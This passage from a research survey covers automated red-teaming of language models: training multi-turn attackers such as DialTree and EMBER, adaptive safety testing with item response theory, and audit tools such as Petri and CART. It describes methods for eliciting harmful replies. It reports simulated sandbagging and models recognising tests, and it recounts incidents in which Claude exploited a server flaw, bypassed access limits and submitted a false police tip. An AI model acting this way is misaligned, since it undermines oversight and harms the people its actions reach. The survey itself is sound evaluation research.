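Further tests on Llama suggest that both levels contribute. The full method reached 75.2%, training only one level gave 40.7% or 47.0%, and using the low level alone gave 31.2%. However, the target in the 75.2% test saw only the latest message, so it couldn't respond to how the tester had set up a request earlier in the conversation. The guides may have improved individual messages or helped the tester react to replies, but these tests don't show a benefit from building up context in the target. A more direct test would keep both levels,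 give the target the full conversation, and compare γ = 0 with a higher value.

### Training on pruned trees

*Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks*, first published in October 2025 and revised in March 2026, introduces DialTree, which combines tree search with GRPO and builds trees only during training. The tester, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, trains on 500 harmful goals against a one-billion-parameter Llama model. On each turn, it writes four alternative messages for every open conversation. The program removes malformed and off-topic messages, then randomly keeps up to 32 conversations.

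Unlike Tempest, DialTree doesn't prune by harmfulness, so it can keep an innocuous opening with a low score. Its topic filter could still remove an opening that seems unrelated to the goal.

A tree makes credit assignment easier because some conversations share their first turns. If D-D-C succeeds and D-D-D fails, the credit and blame for the shared opening partly cancel out, and the difference is attributed to the last move. In a smaller version of the experiment, training on trees produced success rates 9.8 points higher on average than training on separate conversations with the same filters. Removing the filters lowered success rates by 25 points.

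The filters mattered partly because of another credit problem. The tester has to mark its private reasoning and its message with special labels. When a conversation failed, training penalised everything in it, including correct labels, and the share of invalid outputs grew from almost none to over 70%. The solution was to stop penalising the labels when a conversation did worse than average, while still rewarding them in successful ones.

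After training, the tester held one conversation of up to five turns for each of 200 HarmBench goals, with no tree search. GPT-4o judged the replies, and only its highest harm score counted as a success. DialTree averaged an 81.5% success rate across twelve targets, compared with 37.3% for X-Teaming, which was also limited to one attempt. It reached 86% on GPT-4o, 71% on Claude Sonnet 4 and 53.5% on GPT-OSS 20B, even though it was trained only against the small Llama model.

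Testing takes few resources, but it follows a large training effort. The settings allow up to 4 + 16 + 64 + 128 + 128 = 340 target replies per tree, or 1.7 million over ten passes through the 500 goals, though filtering and early successes reduce the number. The practice target is small enough for researchers to run themselves, so each reply takes little compute.

Success rates rose as the maximum conversation length in training increased from one turn to five, then fell slightly at seven. The paper suggests that a single reward at the end becomes too sparse and delayed to guide learning over seven turns. Increasing the group size from 8 to 32 raised the success rate on Mistral 7B from 71.5% to 86.5%.

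### Prior knowledge, offline data and online learning

Huang and colleagues compared different ways of using the target's replies, and divided methods into three families:

- **Prior-only methods** write tests without using the target's replies. Fixed benchmarks belong here, as do tests from a model that has only a description of the goal.
- **Offline methods** use the target's replies to other messages. Huang and colleagues sent the target 140,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and trained a model to reconstruct the user's message from the reply. To find a failure, the tester gives this model the unwanted reply and asks for a message that might have produced it.
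- **Online methods** propose a message, observe the target's reply to it, and learn from the result.

EMBER is an online method that uses a variant of GRPO. For each practice conversation, the tester samples 32 candidate messages. If it is learning to write two turns, each candidate gets a single continuation, so the number of conversations doesn't grow exponentially. Without a penalty for repetition, the tester tended to send the same message twice.

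The three tasks were getting the target to retract a correct answer (73 cases), getting it to violate a preference the user had stated earlier (20 cases), and getting it to produce a specified harmful text (574 cases). The tester was Qwen3-4B. The five newer targets were Mistral 7B v0.3, Llama 3.1 8B, and the 8B, 14B and 32B versions of Qwen3. These are average success rates per generated test across the five:

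| Method | Retraction | Stated preference | Harmful text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing fixed tests | 4.4% | 25.0% | – |
| Prompted model, no target replies | 1.9% | 7.7% | 3.8% |
| Offline training | 10.4% | 0.0% | 14.5% |
| EMBER, one turn | 41.8% | 14.6% | 76.8% |
| EMBER, two turns | 38.7% | 19.3% | 35.0% |
| EMBER, better version for each target | 45.1% | 19.3% | 77.0% |

The paper's headline averages of 45%, 19% and 77% come from the last row. Choosing the better version after seeing the results slightly overstates EMBER's performance, but online learning still wins by a wide margin on two of the tasks. On the stated-preference task, the fixed tests did better.

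Huang and colleagues estimate that each task takes a few thousand queries. For retractions, one-turn training used 32 candidates for each of 73 cases and repeated this three times, for a total of at most 7,008 messages. Offline training needed ten to a hundred times as much data, but a tester can reuse that data for other goals. Huang and colleagues suggest that this reuse could make offline training competitive for a tester with more than a hundred goals.

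EMBER trained on the same 73 retraction cases on which the paper reports its success rate. This is fine for a search, which only has to find failures, but it makes the success rate weak evidence of performance on new cases. Training on just one case gives better evidence of generalisation, and on Mistral it still produced an average success rate of about 30% over all 73, although the result depended heavily on which case the tester trained on.

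Huang and colleagues trained testers on Mistral to write one, two or three turns, with the same number of training passes for each, and both the success rate and the return on queries fell with each extra turn. The drop was larger on the harmful-text task, where the second turn cut the average success rate by more than half. In principle, a two-turn tester could match a one-turn tester by sending something harmless and then its best single message, so the drop probably reflects difficulty in learning rather than a limit of longer conversations. Huang and colleagues suggest that credit becomes harder to assign with more turns, and that the untrained tester rarely tries an indirect opening, so it has little chance to discover that one works.

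The one-turn retraction tester settled on a different single pattern for each of the three targets. On Qwen3-8B it accused the model of confusing two things, on Llama it demanded that the model admit a mistake, and on Mistral it stated a different answer as fact. These differences show that training adapted to the target, but each tester would miss any weakness outside its one pattern. Training several testers, each on a different single case, produced more variety, though some of their patterns rarely worked on the full set.

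### Dependence on judges and resets

Planning gives the judge more influence over what the tester tries. In beam search, the judge's scores determine which conversations continue after each turn. A trained tester learns the judge's errors as part of its policy. When Belaire and colleagues replaced Llama Guard 3 with ShieldGemma 2B as the source of training rewards, the final success rate fell from 75.2% to 62.2%.

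A reward can also accurately measure the wrong behaviour. In EMBER's retraction task, the tester earned more reward when the target was more likely to write "I made a mistake" or a similar phrase. In one published conversation, Llama apologised for its correct answer about the speed of an algorithm and then mostly repeated that answer. Apologising for a correct answer is a less serious fault than adopting a false one. Using separate judges for training and testing, as in DialTree and EMBER's other two tasks, makes it harder for a tester to score well by exploiting one judge's errors, but it doesn't help if both judges measure the wrong behaviour.

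Tree search also depends on resets, because it has to try several messages from the same point. Yan and colleagues set the target's temperature to zero, which makes its replies as predictable as possible. With ordinary random sampling, a saved conversation may contain a reply that the target rarely gives. Suppose the target wavers after a message 10% of the time, and the next message then gets a retraction 80% of the time. A tester who continues from a saved wavering reply will see an 80% success rate, but the same two messages work only 8% of the time from the start. Measuring how often a path works therefore requires replaying it in fresh conversations.

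Some tools for auditing models let the tester roll a conversation back, but a public chatbot may not. A trained tester can still test such a chatbot because it doesn't need to roll back, provided that what it learned on its practice target carries over. DialTree's results suggest that this learning can carry over even when the practice target is much smaller than the model being tested. However, its tester can't go back after a bad reply or switch to another branch if its usual approach fails.

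## Computerized adaptive testing for measuring safety with few tests

Computerized adaptive testing (CAT) measures a trait, such as how safely a model behaves, with as few tests as possible, whereas the methods so far search for failures. CAT comes from education, where an exam such as the GMAT tends to give a harder question after a correct answer and an easier one after a mistake, so that strong candidates don't spend time on easy questions. In safety testing, each question, or item, is a prompt, and the target passes if the judge rates its reply as safe.

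### Trait, difficulty and discrimination

CAT relies on item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that link a subject's trait to its chance of passing each item. The trait is latent, meaning that nobody can observe it directly. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, a target with trait θ passes an item of difficulty b with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

A target passes half the time when its trait equals the item's difficulty, 73% of the time when its trait is one unit higher, and 88% when it is two units higher.

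The two-parameter model adds a discrimination a, which sets how sharply the item separates safer targets from less safe ones:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

Moving from one unit below the difficulty to one unit above it raises the pass rate from 27% to 73% when a = 1, and from 12% to 88% when a = 2. Failing one item with a = 2 affects the estimate of θ as much as failing two items with a = 1. *Position* (2025), a paper on theories of AI capability, points out that two models with the same share of safe replies can therefore get different estimates.

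Adaptive testing first requires calibration, which means estimating each item's difficulty and discrimination by giving it to many models. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) calibrated eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items on up to 192 language models. Discrimination varied roughly tenfold within each benchmark, which counts against the Rasch model, which assumes equal discrimination. A third parameter, which exam designers use to account for lucky guesses, improved the fit only on HarmBench, and only by one of two standard criteria. A lenient judge may explain this improvement, because it passes some replies however unsafe the model is.

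Calibration is unreliable when there are many more items than models. If an item splits the models perfectly, the fit keeps improving as the item's discrimination parameter a grows. On HarmBench, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and found that the 25 items that looked most discriminating in one half kept only 38% of their discrimination in the other. Adding prior distributions that favour moderate values raised this to 76%.

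### How much information an item carries

Fisher information measures how much a response is expected to narrow down θ. Let x be 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The log-likelihood of one response is

x · ln p + (1 − x) · ln(1 − p)

In the two-parameter model, p changes with θ at the rate a·p(1 − p). Differentiating the log-likelihood with respect to θ therefore gives

x · a(1 − p) − (1 − x) · a·p = a(x − p)

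Fisher information is the variance of this expression. Since x has variance p(1 − p), the information is

I(θ) = a²p(1 − p)

An item with a 50% chance of failure has information 0.25a², about 13 times the 0.0196a² of an item with a 2% chance.

If responses are independent, their information adds up, and the standard error of the estimate is approximately one divided by the square root of the total. Ten items at 50% give a standard error of 1/√2.5 = 0.63 when a = 1 and 1/√10 = 0.32 when a = 2. With a = 1, it would take 128 items at 2% to reach the same standard error of 0.63.

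A standard error of 0.63 is large enough that an estimated pass rate of 50% on an item with a = 1 has a 95% interval from 22% to 78%. But ten items can still rank a varied group of models well. If the trait has a standard deviation of 1 across models and the tester uses this as a prior, the standard error for ten items with a = 2 falls to 1/√11 = 0.30, and the estimates correlate at about √(1 − 0.30²) = 0.95 with the true traits.

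### Choosing the next item and deciding when to stop

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard version of the procedure. The tester starts with an estimate of θ = 0, the average for the calibration models. It then repeatedly gives the target the unused item with the most information at the current estimate, has the reply judged, and re-estimates θ from all the responses so far.

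Suppose every item has a = 1 and items of every difficulty are available. The first item has b = 0, and the target fails it. With a standard normal prior, the estimate drops to −0.40, so the next item has b = −0.40. The target passes, and the estimate rises to −0.07. After these two items, the standard error has fallen from 1 to 0.82.

The tester can stop after a fixed number of items or once the standard error is small enough. Both 2026 safety studies compared tests of fixed lengths.

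Choosing the item with the most information can go wrong early on, when the estimate is poor. If the estimate is off by 1.5 units, an item whose difficulty matches the estimate provides information of only 0.04 if its discrimination a is 4, compared with 0.15 if a is 1. In *Nonlinear Sequential Designs for Logistic Item Response Theory Models*, Chang and Ying (2009) constructed a case in which discrimination grows without limit and the estimate never recovers from a bad start. They recommend using less discriminating items first. For the Rasch model, they proved that choosing the most informative item works, and that the variance of the estimate approaches 4/n, the lowest possible, as the number of items n grows.

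A more recent result covers stopping as well. Kim, Ahn and Min (2025), in *On the Optimality of Tracking Fisher Information in Adaptive Testing*, analysed a tester that must estimate θ to within ε with an error probability of at most δ. They proved that any method meeting some mild conditions needs, on average, about

2 ln(1/δ) / (I · ε²)

questions, where I is the information of the best question, and that choosing questions by Fisher information achieves this. The formula is exact only in the limit as δ and then ε approach zero.

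In their simulations with the Rasch model, it took about 790 adaptively chosen questions to estimate the trait to within 0.2 of its true value with 95% confidence. Questions drawn at random from within one unit of the true value took 849, so adaptive choice saved only 7%. The stopping rule also increased the number of questions needed. With a fixed 400 questions, the estimate was off by more than 0.2 in only 4.8% of runs, but a fixed number doesn't come with the same guarantee for every possible trait value.

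The theorem assumes a single trait, independent responses, a known response curve, a continuous range of difficulties, and equal discrimination across questions. Real safety benchmarks violate at least the last two assumptions, so the theorem supports the selection rule but does not guarantee its performance on them.

### The most informative test and the most damaging one

A failure search selects the item most likely to make the target fail, while CAT selects one that the target fails about half the time, if discriminations are equal. If one conversation makes the target fail 95% of the time and another 50%, CAT chooses the second because it carries about five times the information. *Active Inference with People* (Gautheron, Jacoby and Harrison, 2026) draws the same distinction for experiments on people. It classes adaptive testing as a search for knowledge, and the assignment of promising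 treatments, often by bandit methods, as a search for a particular outcome.

The contrast mostly disappears for a very safe model. Consider a target with θ = 4 and a set of items with difficulties from −2 to 2, all with a = 1:

| Item difficulty | Chance of failure | Information | Items for a standard error of 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.2% | 0.002 | 1,014 |
| 0 | 1.8% | 0.018 | 142 |
| 2 | 11.9% | 0.105 | 24 |

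Every item has well below a 50% chance of causing a failure, so the item most likely to cause one is also the most informative. CAT and a failure search would therefore both choose the hardest items. Their choices could still differ if the items varied in discrimination (a). For example, an item with a = 2 and a 5% chance of causing a failure has information 0.19, so CAT would prefer it to the item with an 11.9% chance.

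When failures are rare and a = 1, the total information is roughly the expected number of failures. A test on which the target is expected to fail once therefore adds about as much information as the standard normal prior contains. If the target passes everything, the estimate is finite only because of the prior.

This limits what IRT can do for models near a benchmark's ceiling. On the Anthropic Red Team benchmark, 67 of the 77 models in Spagliardi and colleagues' data had safety scores above 0.95, and IRT gave them trait values from 1.19 to 6.06. Small differences at the top could easily be chance, since a score of 0.999 on 1,000 items means a single failure, though Spagliardi and colleagues present the spread as a finer ranking of the safest models. Better item selection can't fix a lack of hard items. *Raising the Bar* (2024) warns that a fixed set of items can overrate models for this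 reason, and proposes generating new ones. A failure search could supply hard items, although they would still need calibration.

### What ten items can replace

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues calibrated the items on 75% of the models and tested the method on the rest, repeating this with 20 random splits. About ten adaptive items were enough to estimate scores on three benchmarks: HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which contain harmful requests, and OR-Bench-Hard, which contains harmless requests that look harmful. The estimates had a rank correlation of 0.92–0.94 with the full benchmark scores and required 97–99% fewer items.

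Most of that saving comes from using only ten items, so choosing ten at random would achieve it too. With ten items, adaptive selection reduced the error by 18–34% relative to random selection. If random error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, ten adaptive items are about as accurate as 15–23 random ones. The reduction was 4–21% at 25 items, and by 50 items random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

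Spagliardi and colleagues studied six benchmarks, using 29 to 82 models for each. They measured how closely a short test reproduced the full benchmark's ranking of ten models left out of the calibration. The table shows the number of adaptive items needed for a rank correlation of 0.90, and the correlations at that number:

| Benchmark | Full size | Adaptive items needed | Adaptive | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
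| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

Six items replaced 5,694 on AIR-Bench, but adaptive selection had no advantage on HarmBench. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did find an advantage on HarmBench with ten items, but they used more models and measured the error in the score instead of the ranking.

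Adaptive selection failed most clearly on SafetyBench. It did better than random selection with very few items (0.71 against 0.46 with 19), but random selection reached 0.90 with about 556 items, while adaptive selection still hadn't with 3,000. Weak calibration may be part of the reason, since only 19 models were available to estimate the parameters of more than 11,000 items. Spagliardi and colleagues expected larger gains where discrimination varies more between items, but the results only partly fit this. SafetyBench had one of the widest spreads in discrimination, and SimpleSafetyTests, where adaptive selection clearly helped, had the narrowest.

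### Sandbagging and swapped models

A calibrated set of items can also reveal suspicious responses. Sandbagging usually means deliberately underperforming on a test, but in safety testing the worry is that a model will recognise the test and behave more cautiously than usual. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues imitated this by telling models they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. Some models received this instruction for every item, some only for their weakest category of harm, and some only when a trigger phrase appeared.

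One check, called person-fit, looks for unlikely response patterns, such as passing hard items while failing easy ones. When set to flag 10% of ordinary models, it caught 90% of the runs with caution in one category and 97% of those with a trigger, but only 35% of those with caution throughout. The last group is harder to detect because a uniformly cautious model looks like an ordinary model with a higher θ.

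Another check compares the estimate from a 40-item test with an earlier estimate for the same model. It caught 84% of the uniformly cautious runs. The two checks together caught 94–97% of each kind of run. These percentages come from only about 30 runs of each kind, and the models were following an instruction. A model trained to evade the checks could be harder to catch.

The same methods can reveal that a company is serving a different model under the same name, which matters for any search that assumes the target stays the same. A 40-item test could distinguish 99.5% of 8,911 pairs of models on at least one benchmark. For pairs with similar traits, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared individual responses. With 500 items, they correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. They also found that one service's verdicts on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, had changed on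 33.6% of items in two months, compared with the 2.0% expected from ordinary variation.

### What conversations do to the assumptions

Both safety studies used one-shot items, each in a fresh context. This makes local independence plausible, meaning that once θ is fixed, the response to one item gives no information about the response to another. IRT relies on this assumption when it multiplies the probabilities of separate responses to estimate θ. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) explains that the multiplication is unjustified if two items share a factor other than θ.

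Adaptive selection doesn't break this assumption by itself. Chang and Ying cite proofs that most of the standard theory still holds when earlier responses determine the next items. A conversation can break it because earlier messages and replies also change how the target responds to the next message. *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (2025) reports that models were on average 71% more vulnerable after five turns in English than after the first. In the retraction example, a false citation has no single difficulty because its success depends on the moves before it.

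Ignoring this dependence makes the estimate look too precise. Suppose a tester holds two conversations of five turns, each turn has a 50% chance of failure, and a = 1. Treating the turns as ten independent items gives a standard error of 0.63. If all five turns in a conversation always have the same result, there are effectively only two items, and the standard error is 1/√0.5 = 1.41. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes a statistical test for this leftover dependence between pairs of benchmark items.

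Another problem is that newly written messages have no calibration. An adaptive tester such as Crescendo writes each message in response to the latest reply, so no other model has received it in the same context. Sending each new message to 100 models would take far more queries than CAT saves, and an average failure rate near 50% would still have a standard error of about five percentage points. A program could predict the difficulty from the text, but errors in that prediction would affect both the choice of message and the estimate of θ.

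A single trait may also describe safety poorly. In Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' data, one factor explained 47% of the variation between models across the eight benchmarks, while three factors explained 77%. They called these three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Models that did well on HarmBench tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard (a correlation of about −0.7), because strict models also refuse harmless requests. The evidence is strong for at least two factors but weaker for the third.

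Testing safety in conversations may require measuring a further trait. *TurnWise* (2026) found that the general ability to handle multi-turn conversations is distinct from single-turn ability. If the same is true of safety, a model's θ estimated from single-turn prompts would poorly predict its behavior under sustained pressure.

### Whole conversations, linked items and several traits

The simplest remedy is to treat a whole conversation as one item, with a single verdict at the end. If every conversation starts fresh, the results are independent in the same sense as results from one-shot prompts. The item can be a fixed script that every model can receive, or a goal paired with a tester that varies its messages under a fixed policy. In the second case, calibration measures how often that tester succeeds on that goal. The tester mustn't learn between conversations, because the item would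 become harder as the tester improved.

*Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) provides some evidence that long interactions can work as items. The study used a benchmark of 519 questions for a data-analysis agent in commercial use. Each question can take the agent many steps to answer but is scored as a single pass or fail. With 200 questions, the best adaptive method estimated the score on the full benchmark to within 1.03 percentage points on average. However, the study tested only the ability of versions of a single agent, with no tester applying pressure. The developers chose fixed subsets of questions over the adaptive method because fixed subsets were simpler to run.

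With this remedy, five queries produce one result instead of five. Ten five-turn conversations use 50 queries but, at a 50% chance of failure with a = 1, give the same standard error of 0.63 as ten single prompts.

Another remedy keeps the result of every turn but treats the turns of a conversation as a group of linked items, which psychometricians call a testlet. The model adds a term γ that all the turns of one conversation share:

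p = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − b + γ))

If a conversation goes badly, γ absorbs the shared effect, so five failures in one conversation no longer count as five independent pieces of evidence. This corrects the overconfidence but describes conversations only roughly, because γ affects all turns alike, whereas a concession on the second turn can affect the third but not the first. The model also still needs a difficulty for every message.

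A model with several traits gives each target several values of θ and each item a separate discrimination for each trait. In She and Lin's study, the average error with 100 questions was 2.94 percentage points with random selection, 2.92 with an adaptive Rasch test and 1.97 with an adaptive test that used several traits. But more traits mean more parameters to calibrate. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' most flexible version had up to about 25,000 parameters and data from only 134 models, so for short tests they used a separate set of 25 items for each of their three traits. Extra traits also don't make successive turns independent.

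No published study appears to have run CAT on live multi-turn red teaming. Spagliardi and colleagues include prompts from human red-teaming dialogues in their data, but they describe all their benchmarks as one-shot and leave agents for future work. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) proposes calibrated items that test whether a model abandons a correct answer under social pressure, which is the failure in the retraction example.

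A set of scripted conversations would be the easiest to build, but calibrating 500 five-turn scripts on 100 models would take 250,000 queries. Each later test would need 50 queries instead of 2,500, so the calibration would save queries overall after about 102 tests. A developer that tests every new version could reach that number quickly, since She and Lin's agent had 574 benchmark runs in 52 days. However, fixed scripts can stop working as newer models come out, and scripts that almost every model passes provide almost no information.

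## Automated audits of model behaviour

An audit is open-ended testing for undesired behaviour. The tester puts the target in a situation where something might go wrong, and the judge looks for anything troubling in what follows, including behaviour that nobody expected. Calibrated test items and attack goals, by contrast, fix in advance what counts as a failure. Unlike an attack, which can stop at its first success, an audit has no natural stopping point. Most of the methods covered so far also assume that the tester already knows which behaviour to look for. *CART* makes this point about several well-known attack programs, which offer strong ways to construct an attack "once the risk and objective are known".

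### How Petri works

Petri (Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions) is an open-source program for audits of this kind. Anthropic released it in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, uses it too.

Each audit begins with a seed instruction, a short, plain-language description of a situation to explore. One seed in Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the program's current documentation, is about sycophancy towards a user in a manic episode. A language model called the auditor uses that paragraph to invent the user, write the target's system prompt and converse with the target.

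The auditor is the tester. Besides sending messages, it can give the target invented tools, such as an email account, and make up the results of using them. It can also return to an earlier point in the conversation if the target pushes back. When the conversation ends, a judge model scores it from 1 to 10 on up to 38 dimensions and cites the messages behind each score. People then read the conversations with the most worrying scores.

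Rollback, which is on by default, makes those scores closer to a Success@K than to a rate per attempt. If a target goes along with a dubious request 20% of the time, an auditor that can roll back four times has five attempts and gets at least one such reply with probability 1 − 0.8^5 = 67%.

### The first study

In the first study, Anthropic ran Petri on 14 models with 111 seeds, covering behaviours such as deception, sycophancy, power-seeking and resistance to being shut down. On a scale from 0 to 1, average scores for misaligned behaviour ranged from about 0.15 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 to about 0.44 for the worst models. Anthropic described the results as "very provisional", because 111 seeds leave many unusual cases untested and the auditor's abilities limit what it can find. Sonnet 4.5's narrow first place is especially uncertain because its outputs often included speculation that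 it was being tested.

In several audit conversations, models tried to report wrongdoing by the fictional organisation they were working for, without being told to. In a more controlled follow-up experiment, Anthropic gave the target model a routine task, such as summarising documents, with evidence of wrongdoing deep in the files. The researchers then removed one feature of the scenario at a time. Models reported much less often when the system prompt gave them less freedom to act, and somewhat less often when the organisation's leaders weren't involved.

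Some models tried to report plainly harmless conduct, such as putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suggests the models may have been following familiar story patterns more than trying to prevent harm. A search for one fixed goal would probably not have included the sugar scenario.

### Versions 2.0 and 3.0

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) made two changes so that targets would recognise tests less often. A realism classifier checks each of the auditor's actions before the target sees it, and sends back any that look implausible to be rewritten. The researchers also rewrote the seeds, adding concrete names and background so that the auditor improvises less, and moving opportunities for bad behaviour later in the conversation.

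The new seeds and the classifier were tested on ten models. On the Claude models, the rate at which targets said they were in a test fell by a median of 21.7% with the new seeds alone, 37.2% with the classifier alone, and 47.3% with both. The combined drop is close to the 51% or so expected if the two worked independently, so they seem to remove mostly different clues.

Some clues that a scenario is artificial have to stay, because a seed may need to give the target unusual authority or access to secrets to prompt the behaviour under study. The classifier should remove only avoidable clues, such as a user who acts strangely or tools that contradict each other, but it sometimes misclassifies them.

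Version 2.0 also added 70 seeds, for a total of 181. Anthropic warns that the scores are meaningful mainly as comparisons between models, because their absolute level depends on how many seeds could plausibly prompt each behaviour. For example, if none of the 70 new seeds could prompt a behaviour, adding them would lower an average score of 0.10 to 0.06 even if the model stayed the same.

Version 3.0, released in May 2026, separates the auditor from the target in the software so that users can modify each independently. An add-on called Dish runs audits with the target's real system prompt and scaffold, the software around a model that helps it do tasks. Petri now also works with Bloom, a tool that examines one chosen behaviour in depth. With this release, Anthropic handed development to Meridian Labs, an AI evaluation nonprofit, so that people in the industry would see the results as neutral.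 Mitchell (2026) reported the transfer on 8 May in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*.

### Petri as a search

As a sequential search, Petri adapts within a conversation but not between conversations. The auditor chooses each message, tool result and rollback after reading the target's latest reply. It can explore several branches, as in tree search, but it relies on a language model's judgement rather than a formula for balancing exploration and exploitation.

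People choose the seeds, the scoring dimensions, the three models and the maximum number of turns. Every seed has the same default limit of 30 turns, and none of the main settings moves turns from an unproductive seed to a promising one. Because the seeds run in parallel, the result of one can't guide another. The judge scores a conversation only after it ends, so the judge's errors don't misdirect the auditor, although the auditor can still misread a reply.

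Researchers at Anthropic do the slower part of the search by hand. They draft seeds, try them on a few models, read the conversations and revise the seeds that didn't work. They sometimes include older models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which misbehave more readily, to check whether a seed can prompt the behaviour at all. This saves effort but may favour seeds aimed at weaknesses that newer models no longer have.

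Using the same turn limit for every model is a poor fit when models differ in resistance. *ANCHOR* (Song and Qi, 2026), an audit of agents published in July, counted the turns its auditor took on 30 tasks. Open-source models averaged between 3.9 and 4.7 turns, with a maximum of 9, while Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 19.7, with a maximum of 38. By this measure, Haiku was four to five times as resistant. A ten-turn limit would have been enough for every conversation with the open-source models but too short for a typical one with Haiku, and Petri's default of 30 would have cut off the longest. The number of turns is only a rough measure of resistance, though, because a task with many steps can also make a conversation long.

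### Benchmark cases as starting points

CART, which Microsoft researchers published in September 2026, has an explicit rule for allocating its budget. It starts from 4,090 existing cases, mostly from public benchmarks, and sorts its tests into 12 risk categories. After testing each category once, it uses Thompson sampling to choose the next one based on the failures found in each so far. A language model then writes a new test, often by changing the setting, role or format of a benchmark case. The model must also make each test differ from recent ones, so that one success doesn't lead to hundreds of near copies.

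| | Petri | CART |
|---|---|---|
| Starting points | Seeds that people write | Benchmark cases and risk categories |
| Adapts within a conversation | Messages, tool results, rollbacks | Not in the text tests, which have one message each |
| Adapts between conversations | No | Risk category, strategy and wording |
| Budget | Same turn limit for every seed | Thompson sampling, with some scheduled tests |
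| Judge's scores | Help people choose what to read | Guide the next test |

CART was compared mainly with static replay, which sends the benchmark cases unchanged to the same target and uses the same judge. CART produced higher overall failure rates both for ordinary prompts and for agents with simulated tools. The gap was largest for agents, where static replay found almost no failures. On a collection of 760 harmful requests and tasks, GLM-5.2's failure rate was 15 percentage points higher under CART than under static replay.

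But the adaptive search didn't find more of every kind of failure. In the same collection, static replay found some cases where Gemini, Claude, Kimi and GPT used tools beyond permitted limits, while CART's average risk score in this category was zero for all four. The two methods ran different tests, so this isn't a matched comparison, but it shows that a method with a higher total can still find nothing in one category.

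The choice of tester mattered even more than the decision to adapt. In a separate experiment, the researchers kept Kimi K2.6 as the target and tried all 49 combinations of seven testers and seven judges. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge, static replay had a failure rate of 4.1%, while CART's was 9.7% with Claude Opus 4.8 as tester and 77% with GPT-5.5. The main comparison used Claude as tester and Gemini as judge, so it may understate what CART can find. Differences between testers accounted for 73.9% of the variation across the 49 runs, and overall differences between judges for 5.6%. But with GPT-5.5 as tester, the rate ranged from 27.7% to 77% depending on the judge, so some of the highest figures may include many false alarms.

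CART also warns that the share of the search budget given to a type of failure doesn't show how common that failure is. In the agent tests, most of the budget went to malicious tool registration, in which an attacker gets an agent to accept a harmful tool, because the search found failures there early and kept returning to that attack.

Suppose an agent fails 30% of the tests with malicious tools and 2% of all others. A search that spends 90% of its budget on malicious tools will measure a failure rate of 27.2%. If only 1% of real sessions involve such a tool, the failure rate in real use is about 2.3%, and most of those failures occur in sessions without a malicious tool.

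### When the target recognises the test

Anthropic had to discard one set of test results for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often said that it recognised the scenarios as tests. The tests were variations on three extreme scenarios. Anthropic concluded that the model probably recognised many others without saying so, and that its behaviour in these tests was a poor guide to real situations. The developer Simon Willison quotes the passage from the model's system card.

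Recognising a test doesn't always change a model's behaviour much. Upstox reported that Anthropic found a "moderate effect" in Claude Opus 4.6, which generally kept more closely to safety expectations when it suspected a test. Anthropic thought it could still learn about the model's important faults, partly because it also studied the model's internal workings and its behaviour in pilot use.

The Petri 2.0 experiment appears to support that view, but it could easily have missed a real effect. Recognition fell by almost half on the Claude models, yet most of the ten targets misbehaved about as often as before. Suppose a target recognises 20% of tests and misbehaves in 5% of those and 10% of the rest, for an overall rate of 9%. If recognition falls by 47.3%, the overall rate rises only to 9.5%. With a few hundred conversations per target, chance alone can easily move the rate by more than half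 a percentage point.

Two other problems make the result hard to interpret. Anthropic measured recognition only when models put it into words. The researchers also made the opportunities for misbehaviour less obvious, which caused some targets to miss them and would lower the measured rate even if the targets were no safer. The sandbagging checks based on item response theory would be hard to apply here, because they need calibrated items and the auditor generates its scenarios during the audit.

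### When the target's actions are real

Live websites and real accounts remove many of the clues that give a simulation away, but a tester can't undo actions taken on them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of incident. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web access. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

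In one case on 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The police learned of it from Anthropic in October.

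Anthropic attributes most of the incidents to persistence, meaning that Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping. Audits often put obstacles in the target's way on purpose, so they may provoke this behaviour more than ordinary use does. An adaptive search would then repeat the situations that caused trouble.

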